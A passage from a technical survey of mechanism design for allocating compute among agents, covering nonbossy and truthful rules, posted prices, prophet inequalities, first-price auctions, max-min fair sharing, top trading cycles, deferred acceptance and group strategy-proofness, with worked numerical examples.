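Decision lists are also more vulnerable to collusion than posted prices. In the three-agent example, B could pay C 0.75 to report a value of 1. B would gain 1 from getting a unit and C would lose 0.5, so after the payment each would be 0.25 better off. Paes Leme and colleagues cite a result by Goldberg and Hartline that, under a strict condition against collusion, only ordinary sequential posted prices are safe from collusion by even two agents.

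A different line of research also leads to posted prices. In *Serial Dictatorship Mechanisms with Reservation Prices*, Klaus and Nichifor (2019) study the allocation of identical objects, such as appointments at a specialist clinic. They show that the only rules satisfying truthfulness, individual rationality, consistency and a few technical conditions are those with a fixed order of priority and a reservation price for each agent. A rule is consistent if, when some agents leave with what it gave them, applying it again to the remaining agents and objects gives those agents the same result as before. Thomson notes that any consistent rule is nonbossy. If an agent changes its report but gets the same as before, its departure leaves the others with the same problem as before, so a consistent rule must give them the same result.

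### One decision for everyone

Sometimes all agents have to share one result, as when the users of a cluster share a maintenance schedule or a model version. If no money is involved, every rule for choosing that result is nonbossy, since an agent can't change the others' result without changing its own. Thomson makes this point about public decisions in general, and *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) makes it about voting.

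When a rule includes payments, an agent may be able to change what the others pay without changing the decision. Suppose daytime maintenance is worth 10 to A and night-time maintenance is worth 7 to B. Under VCG payments, which work here as in a second-price auction, maintenance takes place during the day and A pays 7. If B reports 0 instead, the schedule is the same and B still pays nothing, but A's payment falls to 0.

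In Theorem 3, Paes Leme and colleagues consider a finite number of possible decisions, each of which an agent might value at any amount of zero or more. They prove that a truthful and nonbossy rule must either be a dictatorship, in which one agent's report determines the decision and all the payments, or use at most two outcomes.

The proof relies on a result about voting without money, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. They showed that if voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only voting rule under which nobody ever gains by misreporting is a dictatorship. Under plurality voting, for example, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do better to vote for her second choice.

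To see how this applies to rules with payments, suppose the users must choose between a day, a mixed and a night schedule. By the payment theorem, each schedule comes with a fixed bill. Say A pays 2 for the day schedule, A and B pay 1 each for the mixed one, and B pays 2 for the night one. The users are then choosing between three packages, each a schedule with its bill. They rank the packages by value minus payment, and every ranking is possible. For example, if A values night at 3, day at 4 and mixed at 2, its utilities after paying are 3, 2 and 1, so it ranks night first, day second and mixed last.

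The choice can depend only on these rankings, because if two valuations ranked the packages the same way but led to different packages, an agent with one of them would gain by reporting the other. The rule is therefore a voting rule in which the packages are the candidates and nobody gains by lying. If three or more packages can win, it must be a dictatorship.

Payments usually offer a way around this result. Mishra and Quadir (2014), in *Non-bossy single object auctions*, recall Roberts's 1979 theorem about truthful rules with payments, for three or more options and unrestricted valuations. If every option can win, such a rule chooses the option that maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' values plus a constant specific to that option. A dictatorship puts all the weight on one agent, while VCG weights everyone equally, so that agents who care more have more influence. But to keep agents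 truthful, VCG bases each agent's payment on how strongly the others feel, which nonbossiness prohibits.

With two outcomes, a majority vote still works. Users could vote on whether to switch to a new model, with each paying 1 if the switch went ahead. A user would vote yes if the new model was worth at least 1 more to it than the old one. The result would be the same whether those in favour valued the improvement at 1.10 or 100.

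A designer who knows something about the agents' preferences has more freedom. The median rule in the previous section is truthful and nonbossy without being a dictatorship, because people who want a number as close as possible to their favourite can't have every possible ranking. None of them ranks both 3 and 9 above 5, for instance. The theorem also doesn't cover the VCG-type payments that Saijo and his co-authors found to be nonbossy, because the agents there choose an amount on a continuous scale rather than one of a finite number of decisions.

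### Nonbossiness without payments

Mishra and Quadir use a version of nonbossiness that ignores payments, which some economists call non-monetary. Under this version, if an agent changes its report and this doesn't affect whether it gets the item, it can't affect who else gets it either. The second-price auction satisfies this as long as the seller breaks ties consistently, such as by a fixed order. Suppose three agents report 10, 10 and 8, and the first wins the tie. If the third then reports 9 and the seller gives the item to the second agent instead, the third has changed the winner without changing its own result.

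The non-monetary version does exclude some truthful rules. Mishra and Quadir give an example with two agents. The second agent gets the item if the first reports 1 and the second reports 2, but neither gets it if the first raises its report to 2.5.

Mishra and Quadir show that, under a mild continuity condition, every rule that is truthful and nonbossy in this sense converts each agent's report into a score that never falls as the report rises. The item goes to the agent with the highest score, or to nobody if all the scores are negative, and a fixed order settles ties. If the score is the reported value, the rule is the second-price auction. Other scores produce auctions with a reserve price (a minimum price set by the seller) or the auction that Roger Myerson designed in 1981 to maximise revenue.

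Posted prices can also take this form, though they don't meet the continuity condition. A scores 2 if its report is at least its price, B scores 1 if its report is at least its own price, and either scores −1 otherwise. A then gets the item whenever it is willing to pay its price, and B gets it if A isn't willing and B is. In any truthful auction where losers pay nothing, the winner pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won. For A, this is always its posted price, because its score jumps there. If the scores were the reported values themselves, the lowest winning report would depend on the rivals' bids.

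So a seller who ignores payments can keep auctions in which a bidder's price depends on the other bids. Basu and Mukherjee's *Characterization of Vickrey auction with reserve price for multiple objects* adds two more conditions, one of which is roughly that an agent's utility must not depend on its name. The only truthful one-item rule that meets all the conditions is the second-price auction with a reserve price.

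Paes Leme and colleagues say it isn't clear what kind of manipulation the non-monetary version would prevent. Their proof of Theorem 1 suggests one answer. Under a truthful rule, an agent that changes its report but keeps the same allocation also keeps the same payment. The non-monetary version ensures that the other agents' allocations stay the same in that case. It therefore prevents manipulation by agents whose secondary preferences are about who else gets the item but not about what anyone pays.

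An AI agent might have such preferences if it wanted certain users' jobs to run but didn't care what those users paid. A seller who was sure of this could safely use a second-price auction. But the broker with two clients wants to lower the winning client's bill, and a competitor may want to raise it.

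## What these auctions cost in efficiency, revenue and equal treatment

A seller with one item who wants a truthful and nonbossy rule has to make take-it-or-leave-it offers in a fixed order. The item may then go to an agent who values it less than someone later in the order, and two agents with the same value can get different outcomes because of their places in it. Aradhye and colleagues prove impossibility theorems about both drawbacks, starting from agents whose only secondary aim is spite.

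### Spite-free equilibrium

Aradhye and his co-authors had spectrum auctions in mind, where a bidder may want to raise the price a competitor pays. In their model, an agent choosing among bids that are equally good for itself prefers one that lowers a rival's gain without raising anyone else's. Bids form a spite-free equilibrium if no agent can increase its own gain by changing its bid, or harm a rival in this way without reducing its own gain. Among individually rational rules, only ordered take-it-or-leave-it offers make honest bidding a spite-free equilibrium whatever the agents' values.

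Paes Leme and colleagues require more, because their rules have to withstand any secondary preference. A weaker requirement could have allowed more rules, but Aradhye and colleagues prove that a rule that is safe from cautious spite is also safe from an extreme kind that ignores gains to third parties. Their proof uses an argument along these lines. Suppose C can harm A by shifting the item from A to B. If B gains from the shift, a cautiously spiteful C would not make it. But if B's value equals the price it would pay, B gains nothing, so C can harm A without helping anyone.

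They also require honest bidding to be best only in cases where the other agents bid honestly. For an agent's own gain, this is equivalent to requiring it to be best whatever the others bid, because any bids they make could be honest.

Agents in this model report only a value, so the rule has to decide what happens when A's value exactly equals its price. If B is next in line and would gain from an offer, the rule must sell to a spiteful A, who could otherwise bid slightly more, buy at no gain and deprive B. But the rule must not sell to a kind A, so no fixed treatment of ties suits both. Paes Leme and colleagues avoid this problem by having agents report how they break ties.

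The result extends to several identical units if each further unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. Each agent in turn buys as many units as it wants at its own fixed price per unit. When the items differ, an agent that gains equally from two of them can take the one the next agent wants. Aradhye and colleagues have no full description of the rules that prevent this.

Their impossibility results concern a single item. A rule is anonymous if swapping two agents' bids swaps their results. Suppose A comes before B and both are willing to pay their prices. A gets the item if A bids 9 and B bids 8, and still gets it if they swap bids, although anonymity would then give it to B. The only anonymous rule that meets the other conditions is therefore the one that never sells. The example also rules out efficiency, since B loses after the swap despite bidding more. Aradhye and colleagues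 call a rule efficient if no loser outbids the winner, and never selling passes only because there is no winner. If efficiency means that the item always goes to whoever values it most, no rule qualifies. Paes Leme and colleagues note that no truthful and nonbossy rule for one item can maximise revenue either.

### Two bidders with uniform values

These theorems don't quantify the loss. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The higher value is 2/3 on average, so an efficient rule would achieve an average welfare of 2/3.

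Now suppose the seller offers the item to one bidder at a price p and, if that bidder refuses, gives it to the other for nothing. The first bidder buys with probability 1 − p and then has an average value of (1 + p)/2. Otherwise the item goes to a bidder with an average value of 1/2. Expected welfare is

(1 − p)(1 + p)/2 + p/2 = (1 + p − p²)/2,

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.625, or 93.75% of 2/3. The item goes to the wrong bidder a quarter of the time, but the two values then differ by only 1/6 on average.

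The rule that maximizes revenue is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. Both bidders exceed the reserve a quarter of the time, and the winner then pays 2/3 on average. Half the time only one does, and it pays 1/2. Expected revenue is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. With posted prices, the best price for the last bidder is 1/2, which brings in 1/4 on average. A price t for the first bidder then yields t(1 − t) + t/4, which peaks at 25/64 when t = 5/8. This is again 93.75% of the best, and more than the 1/3 that a second-price auction earns without a reserve. The same prices can't achieve both results, though. Those that maximize welfare earn only 0.25, and those that maximize revenue reduce welfare to 0.54.

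Aradhye and colleagues extend the revenue calculation to more bidders. If the best price for the first bidder is t, the best price for a new bidder placed ahead of it is (1 + t²)/2. The resulting prices (1/2, 5/8, 89/128 and so on) also equal the highest welfare that posted prices can achieve with one, two, three or more bidders, and their squares equal the highest revenue.

| Bidders | Efficient welfare | Welfare with posted prices | Share | Optimal revenue | Revenue with posted prices | Share |
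|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 93.8% | 0.417 | 0.391 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 92.7% | 0.531 | 0.483 | 91.0% |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.775 | 93.0% | 0.672 | 0.601 | 89.4% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.861 | 94.7% | 0.818 | 0.741 | 90.6% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 99.1% | 0.980 | 0.963 | 98.2% |

As the number of bidders grows, the relative loss first rises and then shrinks. Aradhye and colleagues show that it approaches zero if bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution and that distribution has a highest possible value. The seller can offer every bidder a price slightly below that value and, with enough bidders, someone will almost certainly pay it. They leave open how large the loss is in general for a given number of bidders, and what happens when bidders' values come from different distributions.

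### Worst-case guarantees

Research on prophet inequalities has answered much of this. It compares a gambler, who sees random values one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot, with a prophet, who sees them all and takes the highest. A seller who makes offers one at a time is in the gambler's position. A guarantee of 0.5 means that the seller can achieve, on average, at least half of efficient welfare for any distributions of independent values.

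*Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (Arsenis and Kleinberg, 2022) gives the standard example of why a seller who can't choose the order of buyers can't guarantee more than half the efficient value. In it, an item is always worth 1 to A, while it is worth 100 to B with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise. An efficient rule achieves an average value of 1.99. A seller who has to approach A first achieves only 1 on average, whether it sells to A or waits for B. If it could approach B first, at a price of 50, and then offer the item to A at a price below 1, it would achieve the full 1.99.

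| Order of offers | Best known guarantee | Upper limit | Guarantee if the seller knows only the average highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, possibly badly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.6902 | 0.7254 | 0.6902 |
| Chosen by the seller | 0.745 | 0.7454 | 0.6902 (by drawing lots) |
| Any order, identical distributions | 0.7454 | 0.7454 | 0.7419 |

The 0.745 figure comes from *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (Peng and Tang, 2026). Their method draws a random arrival time for each agent and sets a price that depends on the agent and the time. They design the draws so that an agent's chance of getting the item, given its value, is 0.745 times the chance that this value is the highest. The method draws all the times before making any offers, so each set of draws produces an ordinary sequence of posted prices, and at least one of these sequences must do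 as well as the average. Finding the best order is NP-hard, even if each agent has only three possible values.

To use this method, the seller must know the distribution of every agent's value. *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who know only the number of agents and the average of the highest value. Charging everyone half of that average guarantees at least 50% of efficient welfare, whatever order the agents arrive in. In the uniform example, this price is 1/3 and achieves 89%. If the agents arrive in random order, the seller can guarantee 69.02% with a price that starts high and falls to zero on a schedule fixed beforehand.

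A seller using a nonbossy rule has to gather its information before the sale. Feng and colleagues mark which of the known guarantees rely on adaptive rules, where the values of agents already rejected affect later decisions. In the best-known adaptive rule, a seller with no prior information collects reports from roughly the first 37% of agents, then sells to the first later agent whose value exceeds all of theirs. Agents in the opening group can't win, so they can change their reports to raise or lower the threshold for later agents without affecting their own outcomes.

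Using past data avoids this problem. Dütting, Feldman and Molina recall in *Fair Prophets* (2026) that one earlier value from each agent's distribution is enough for a guarantee of 0.5. Using past data is safe only if the agents don't expect their bids to affect later sales.

The seller can extend the same guarantees to revenue by applying them to virtual values, Myerson's measure of how much selling to an agent adds to expected revenue. For a uniform value v, the virtual value is 2v − 1, so the price of 5/8 corresponds to a virtual value of 1/4, which is what the seller expects to earn from the remaining bidder. This requires more knowledge because virtual values depend on the whole distribution, not just its average.

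### Giving up truthfulness instead

First-price auctions are nonbossy and can avoid these losses, but bidders have to work out how far below their values to bid. *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) illustrates this with Vickrey's original example, in which two bidders again have uniform values. If B bids half its value, a bid of b (up to 1/2) wins with probability 2b, so A's expected gain is (v − b) × 2b. This is highest at b = v/2, so both bidding half their values is an equilibrium. The higher value always wins, and the seller earns 1/3, or 5/12 with the best reserve price. Each bidder with a positive value has only one best bid, so a secondary preference about the other bidder doesn't change what it bids.

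Pycia and Raghavan use average payments to prove that essentially no other nonbossy and individually rational rule achieves this. Efficiency determines what a winner with a given value pays on average. In a second-price auction, a winner with a value of 0.8 may pay anything from 0 to 0.8, and pays 0.4 on average. Under a nonbossy rule, losing bids can't change what the winner pays, so the winner must pay exactly 0.4, its bid in the first-price auction. A similar argument shows that the first-price auction with the best reserve price is essentially the only such rule that maximises revenue.

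The theorem assumes that all values come independently from one distribution and that the bidders are in equilibrium. Bidding half your value can be a mistake if the rival does something else. For example, if A's value is 0.8 and B will bid 0.3, A does better by bidding 0.31 than 0.4.

When bidders' values come from different distributions, equilibria can be complicated and inefficient. In another of Jin and Lu's examples, the item is always worth 1 to A, while B's value is uniform between 0 and 1. A randomizes its bid in every equilibrium. In the simplest one, A bids at random between 1/2 and 3/4. If B's value is 3/4, B bids 2/3 and wins about 55% of the time, even though the item is worth more to A.

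Jin and Lu prove that first-price auctions achieve at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, of the maximum possible welfare in equilibrium, and that no higher guarantee is possible. This is well above the 74.5% for posted prices. But it depends on the bidders finding an equilibrium, and Jin and Lu knew of no efficient algorithm for computing even an approximate one.

Bidders could leave the guessing to software that learns from experience. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) simulates repeated auctions between two learning agents whose users value each item at 1 and 0.5. In second-price auctions, the higher-value user's agent soon wins every time but pays only about 0.27 on average. The other agent earns zero from every losing bid, so it never settles on its honest bid of 0.5. Even without secondary preferences, this indifference among losing bids costs the seller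 almost half the revenue that honest bidding would bring. A user may also gain by exaggerating its value to its own agent.

In first-price auctions, the price settles near 0.5 and users have no reason to mislead their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for a broad class of learning algorithms, provided that bidding converges. Other algorithms can settle on much lower bids.

The two auctions differ largely in who has to know the market. With posted prices, an agent needs to know only its own value, but the seller has to estimate the agents' values, and errors in those estimates reduce welfare or revenue. In a first-price auction without a reserve, the seller needs no estimates, but each bidder has to predict the others' bids. Pycia and Raghavan report that all the major online advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2019, after bidders began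 to suspect that others were manipulating the prices they paid.

### Drawing the order at random

The impossibility result on anonymity covers only rules that don't randomise. A seller can draw the order of offers at random before anyone reports, and attach prices to places in the order rather than to particular agents. Whatever the order, the seller is using ordinary posted prices, so no agent can help or harm another without loss to itself. In the uniform example, randomising doesn't reduce welfare, which is 0.625 whoever goes first.

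The bidders then have equal prospects until the draw sets their order. With prices of 1/2 for the first bidder and 0 for the second, the first gains 1/8 on average and the second gains 1/4. A bidder with a value of 0.4 never gets the item when drawn first, but gets it half the time when drawn second.

The seller can reduce this inequality by charging both bidders the same price. The best common price for welfare is 1/3, but a bidder willing to pay it is certain to get the item if it goes first and has only a one-in-three chance if it goes second. Arsenis and Kleinberg call a rule time-independent if an agent's chance of getting the item, given its value, doesn't depend on its place in the order, and identity-independent if this chance doesn't depend on who the agent is. Their method achieves both by holding back some early offers. In the uniform example, the seller charges 0.268 and offers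 the item to the first bidder only 57.7% of the time. The item is then still available for the second bidder 57.7% of the time, so both places are equally good.

| Rule for two uniform bidders | Welfare | Share of efficient welfare | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of 1/2 and 0, random order | 0.625 | 93.8% | prospects before the draw |
| Price of 1/3 for both, random order | 0.593 | 88.9% | also the price |
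| Price of 0.268 for both, some first offers held back | 0.536 | 80.4% | also the chances in each place |

Arsenis and Kleinberg prove that a rule with both kinds of fairness can always achieve at least half of efficient welfare. But if the seller must always allocate the item, a rule with either kind of fairness cannot guarantee any positive fraction of that welfare.

A random order loses more welfare when agents differ. In the example with a guaranteed value of 1 and a rare value of 100, a random order achieves only about 75% of efficient welfare, while the right order achieves all of it. A random draw also gives each agent, rather than each user, an equal chance of going first, so a user who enters two agents against a single rival will have one of them in first place two times out of three.

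Equal chances don't produce equal results either. Dütting and colleagues study a divisible good and compare fairness in average results with fairness in every outcome. For average results, the seller can guarantee half of what the prophet could achieve, however strongly the seller favours the worst-off agent. If the seller wants fairness in every outcome and puts enough weight on the worst-off, the guarantee with n agents falls to 1/n, no better than always splitting the good equally. A single compute slot can't be split, so one agent gets it and the others get nothing. With a common price of 1/3 and a random order, an agent that values the slot at 0.4 has the same two-in-three chance of getting it as one that values it at 0.9.

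## Dividing quotas without money

Many operators of shared computers divide capacity among their users by fair shares or priority lists instead of selling it. Without payments, nonbossiness concerns only what each agent gets. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on money, so it still works as long as no agent is indifferent between two different allocations for itself. This condition often fails with quotas, because a user may not care which of two identical machines it gets, or whether some of its capacity sits idle.

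### Fair shares

Max-min fair sharing, which economists call the uniform rule, divides a single resource among agents that each want a particular amount. If the requests exceed the capacity, the operator gives each agent its request or a common cap, whichever is smaller, and sets the cap so that the shares add up to the capacity. If the capacity is 10 and A, B and C request 2, 5 and 8, the cap is 4 and the shares are 2, 4 and 4. Proportional sharing instead reduces all requests by the same factor, here to two-thirds of the original amounts.

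| Requests by A, B and C | Max-min shares | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 4, 4 | 1.33, 3.33, 5.33 |
| 2, 5, 16 | 2, 4, 4 | 0.87, 2.17, 6.96 |
| 2, 10, 8 | 2, 4, 4 | 1, 5, 4 |
| 1, 5, 8 | 1, 4.5, 4.5 | 0.71, 3.57, 5.71 |

Under max-min sharing, C gains nothing by asking for 16 instead of 8. An agent at the cap can change its share only by requesting less than 4, which would give it a share further from the amount it wants, and an agent below the cap already gets what it wants. The rule is therefore truthful if agents have single-peaked preferences, meaning that they like a share less the further it is from their ideal amount in either direction.

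Max-min sharing is also nonbossy because it is consistent. Once one agent has its share, the others divide the rest by the same rule. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) shows that it is the only efficient and consistent rule that gives an agent an equal share whenever it wants exactly that and leaves no obvious manipulation. Roughly, a manipulation is obvious if the worst possible outcome of lying is better than the worst possible outcome of honesty.

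Proportional sharing is also nonbossy. As long as another agent requests something, a larger request always brings a larger share, so an agent can't change its request and keep the same share. But this also rewards inflated requests. For example, B wants 5 and can get exactly 5 by asking for 10. Bonifacio (2025), in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences*, derives nonbossiness from a stronger property called replacement monotonicity. Under this property, if a change in one agent's preferences doesn't reduce its own share, nobody else's share rises, and if the change doesn't increase its own share, nobody else's falls.

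Max-min sharing lets an agent hurt others by claiming capacity it won't use, and the definition of nonbossiness doesn't rule this out. Suppose A can use only 2 units but doesn't mind having more. If it asks for 5, all three agents get 3.33, so B and C each lose 0.67 and A loses nothing. The rule still counts as nonbossy because A's allocation has changed, but it fails welfare nonbossiness, and a spiteful A can exploit this. The operator could take back idle capacity, but A might then run pointless jobs to keep it.

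Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested four versions of the uniform rule in a laboratory with 160 people. Pairs divided 20 units, and each person lost one point for every unit between their share and their ideal amount. Each knew the other's ideal amount. When they simply submitted requests, they reached the intended division only about half the time, and even then the requests were often not honest. With ideal amounts of 17 and 5, for example, the intended division is 15 and 5, and the first person gets 15 by requesting 15 or more. Because the rule is nonbossy, this kind of misreport doesn't change the other person's share.

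Pairs could also get stuck on the wrong division. The rule had to hand out all 20 units, so if both people asked for 10, neither could change the result alone. Showing them the provisional division as they chose helped a lot. An obviously strategy-proof version did no better than the simple one, unlike in Li's experiments.

Some jobs don't fit the single-peaked assumption. One might run either a large model that needs eight accelerators or a smaller version that needs two, so five would cost more to run than two and do no more work. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, give similar examples from irrigation and fishing quotas. They prove that if agents can have any preferences with a single best amount, no efficient and truthful rule guarantees every agent a share it likes at least as much as an equal share. With more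 than two agents, every efficient rule that uses only the ideal amount from an agent's preferences when setting that agent's share is also bossy.

### Priority lists and trades

Agents that need whole machines or clusters can choose in a fixed order, each taking its favourite from what is left. This rule is called serial dictatorship. It is truthful because an agent's report doesn't affect what is left when its turn comes. It is nonbossy because an agent that changes its report but still gets the same machine or cluster leaves the same options for those after it.

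Top trading cycles is a rule for agents that already hold clusters. Each agent points to the agent holding the cluster it likes best, and it may point to itself. When the pointing forms a loop, each agent in the loop takes the cluster it pointed to and leaves. The remaining agents point again, and this repeats until everyone has left.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 hold clusters b, a and c. Agent 1 ranks a first and then b, agent 2 ranks b first and then a, and agent 3 ranks a first and then c. Agents 1 and 2 point to each other and swap. Agent 3 keeps c because neither of the others ranks c first. If agent 3 had ranked c first, the allocation would have been the same.

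An agent can't lose by waiting for its favourite cluster. If a chain of agents leads to that agent, none of the others can leave before it does, because each is waiting for the next. Any cluster it could have obtained early is therefore still available later.

*On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (Klaus, 2026) reviews what economists know about the top trading cycles rule. Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that, when agents have strict rankings, it is the only rule that is truthful and efficient and never leaves an agent with something worse than it started with. The rule is also nonbossy.

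Both rules favour some agents, either through the order or through the initial holdings, but the operator can draw these at random. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) cites a relevant result by Sophie Bade. If agents are randomly assigned to the roles in any efficient, truthful and nonbossy rule that gives each agent one object, each agent has exactly the same chances as under serial dictatorship with a random order. An operator that plans to randomise anyway therefore can't improve any agent's chances by choosing a more elaborate rule of this kind.

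### Deferred acceptance

Clusters may have different priority lists, for example because each puts the team that paid for it first. Deferred acceptance respects these lists, but the chain of displacements that Cleo set off among the students can also happen among computing jobs. Suppose the three agents have the same rankings as before and each cluster has one slot. The priority list for a is 2, 3, 1, and the list for b is 1, 2. Agent 3 displaces agent 1 at a, agent 1 then displaces agent 2 at b, and agent 2 displaces agent 3 at a, leaving agent 3 with c. If agent 3 requests c first, it still gets c, but agents 1 and 2 get their first choices.

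When all agents report honestly, agents 1 and 2 would both like to swap what they receive. Deferred acceptance rules this out because agent 3 also wants a and has priority over agent 1 for it, even though agent 3 can't get a as long as agent 2 is willing to take it.

A kind agent 3 can therefore help the others by dropping a request that it knows will fail. Duque-Rosas and colleagues point out that when an agent drops requests and keeps its own place, any others whose places change are better off. A spiteful agent 3 can instead harm the others by adding such a request. If it likes c best but knows that agent 2 will displace it from a, it can request a first, push the other two into their second choices and still get c.

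The chain is possible because the two lists conflict. The list for a puts agent 2 above agent 3 and agent 3 above agent 1, while the list for b puts agent 1 above agent 2. Haluk Ergin showed in 2002 that deferred acceptance is nonbossy exactly when the lists contain no cycle of this kind. If every cluster used the same list, deferred acceptance would give the same result as serial dictatorship in that order. An operator can avoid cycles if it writes the lists itself, and deferred acceptance is then safe from all secondary preferences. It may be unable to avoid cycles if it has promised different teams priority on different clusters.

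Choosing another stable rule doesn't help. Suppose agent 3 likes c best and wants agents 1 and 2 to do badly. Agent 3 gets c in both stable results, but agents 1 and 2 get their first choices in one and their second choices in the other.

- If the rule picks the result with first choices, agent 3 can request a first, which leaves the other result as the only stable one.
- If the rule picks the result with second choices, agent 2 can refuse to accept a. The only stable result then gives it b, its favourite.

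In either case, some agent gains by lying. Duque-Rosas and his co-authors make this argument with five students, four of whom care only about their own school and their schoolmates.

Their result about schoolmates, which they call local nonbossiness, is more encouraging for clusters with several slots. An agent may care who shares its cluster, since other jobs can slow its own, but under deferred acceptance it has no reason to lie to influence who they are. Similarly, an agent left without a place has no reason to lie to influence who else is left out, because it can't change that. Local nonbossiness also limits collusion. If a group of agents can misreport so that one gains and none loses, its members can't all have been on the same cluster.

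Local nonbossiness doesn't stop a broker with clients on several clusters from misreporting for one to help another.

### When the providers report too

So far the priority lists have been fixed and public. If cluster owners also report whom they would like to serve, they can be bossy too. *Impossibility of stable and nonbossy matching mechanisms* (Kojima, 2010) proved that no rule for such two-sided markets is both stable and nonbossy. *Theory Bossiness*, a proof checked by computer in Isabelle, confirms this result and extends it to matches that also specify contract terms.

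The computer-checked proof uses three agents (1, 2 and 3) and three providers (x, y and z). Agents 1 and 2 rank the providers in the order z, y, x, and agent 3 ranks them x, y, z. Provider x ranks the agents 1, 2, 3, provider z ranks them 3, 2, 1, and provider y accepts nobody.

| Reports | Stable results |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 with x, 3 with z |
| Agent 2 refuses every provider | 1 with x, 3 with z; or 1 with z, 3 with x |
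| Agent 2 refuses, and y will accept anyone | 1 with z, 3 with x |

Agent 2 and provider y remain unmatched throughout, but one of them can change the other agents' matches whichever matching the rule gives in the middle row. If the rule matches 1 with z and 3 with x, agent 2 has changed their matches by withdrawing. If it matches 1 with x and 3 with z, provider y can change their matches by offering to accept anyone.

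Kojima's theorem doesn't apply when only the agents report. Duque-Rosas and colleagues cite a proof that the version of deferred acceptance in which the clusters make the offers is stable and nonbossy for the agents. But this version isn't truthful. In the three-cluster example, suppose instead that agent 3 likes c best. The clusters offer a to agent 2, b to agent 1 and c to agent 3. If agent 2 turns down a, agent 3 turns it down too, so agent 1 takes a and agent 2 gets b, which it prefers to a. Since ordinary deferred acceptance is the only rule that is both stable and truthful, an operator with conflicting priority lists can't have stability, truthfulness and nonbossiness together.

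### Groups of agents

A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport in a way that helps at least one member and hurts none. A bossy rule may not be group strategy-proof even when no single agent can gain by misreporting. In an example from *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026), agent 1 always gets the same object, but its report determines which of two other objects goes to agent 2 and which goes to agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 can then choose the report that gets agent 2 the object it prefers, without knowing anything about agent 3.

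Szilvia Pápai proved in 2000 that when agents have strict rankings and each gets one object, a rule is group strategy-proof exactly when it is truthful and nonbossy. In the harder half of the proof, we change reports one agent at a time. We suppose that a group gains by lying, and give each member a new ranking that puts the object it would get from the joint lie first and the object it would get from honesty second.

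If the members switch to these rankings one by one from their honest reports, truthfulness ensures that each keeps the object it got by reporting honestly, and nonbossiness ensures that nobody else's object changes. If they switch one by one from their false reports, each keeps the object it got by lying, and again nobody else's object changes. Both sequences end with the same reports and therefore the same allocation, so the lie did not change the allocation and no member gained from it.

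Klaus shows that this equivalence fails when some objects are identical. Her examples use houses but apply equally to machines. Agents 1 and 2 hold identical machines of type A, and agent 3 holds one of type B. They all keep their own machines unless agent 1 asks for type B and agent 3 asks for type A. In that case, if agent 2 asks for type A, agents 1 and 3 swap. If agent 2 asks for type B, agent 1 gets agent 2's machine, agent 2 gets agent 3's, and agent 3 gets agent 1's.

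This rule is truthful and nonbossy. Suppose agents 1 and 3 prefer type A and agent 2 prefers type B. If all three are honest, each keeps its own machine. If agent 1 asks for type B instead, it gets a machine identical to its own, and the other two get the types they want. The rule still counts as nonbossy because agent 1 ends up with a different machine, but agent 1 has helped the others without making itself worse off. An agent whose secondary preference is to help others would tell this lie without any agreement with them.

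The equivalence also fails in the other direction. Suppose a rule swaps the identical machines of agents 1 and 2 whenever agent 3 asks for type A, and the allocation never changes otherwise. This rule is bossy, but no group can gain from the swap because no agent cares about it.

Klaus proves that, with identical objects, a rule is group strategy-proof exactly when it is truthful and welfare nonbossy. An operator with many interchangeable machines should therefore check whether an agent can affect others without affecting its own utility, and ignore which physical machine the agent gets. Top trading cycles passes this check if it breaks each agent's ties between identical machines in an order fixed in advance.

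Bonifacio notes that truthfulness and nonbossiness again imply group strategy-proofness when agents with single-peaked preferences share a single divisible resource, so max-min sharing is safe from coordinated misreporting by groups. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026) describes a related rule by Hervé Moulin that remains group strategy-proof when the shares must also satisfy joint limits that treat all agents alike.

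Bonifacio also shows that the protection disappears when there are several resources. Suppose two agents share 10 processors and 10 units of memory. Each wants as much of both as possible, but agent 1 cares more about processors and agent 2 more about memory. If the operator applies max-min sharing to each resource separately, both agents get 5 of each. If agent 1 instead requests only 3 units of memory and agent 2 only 3 processors, agent 1 gets 7 processors and 3 units of memory, agent 2 gets the reverse, and both may be better off. Neither would do this alone, because it would end up with less. No truthful rule avoids the difficulty entirely, since with several resources a rule can't be truthful and efficient and also treat agents with the same preferences equally.

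Lotteries have a similar weakness. Suppose four agents choose in random order among two good clusters, a and b, and two poor ones, c and d. Agents 1 and 2 rank them a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, c, d. Each agent has a 5/12 chance of its favourite and a 1/12 chance of its second choice. If agents 1 and 2 falsely rank b last and agents 3 and 4 falsely rank a last, each agent's chance of its favourite rises to 1/2 while its chances of c and d stay at 1/4 each, so all four are better off. Ben Zaquen and Holzman cite another theorem by Bade, that no lottery rule can be group strategy-proof, treat agents with the same rankings equally and always produce efficient allocations.

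### Several machines each

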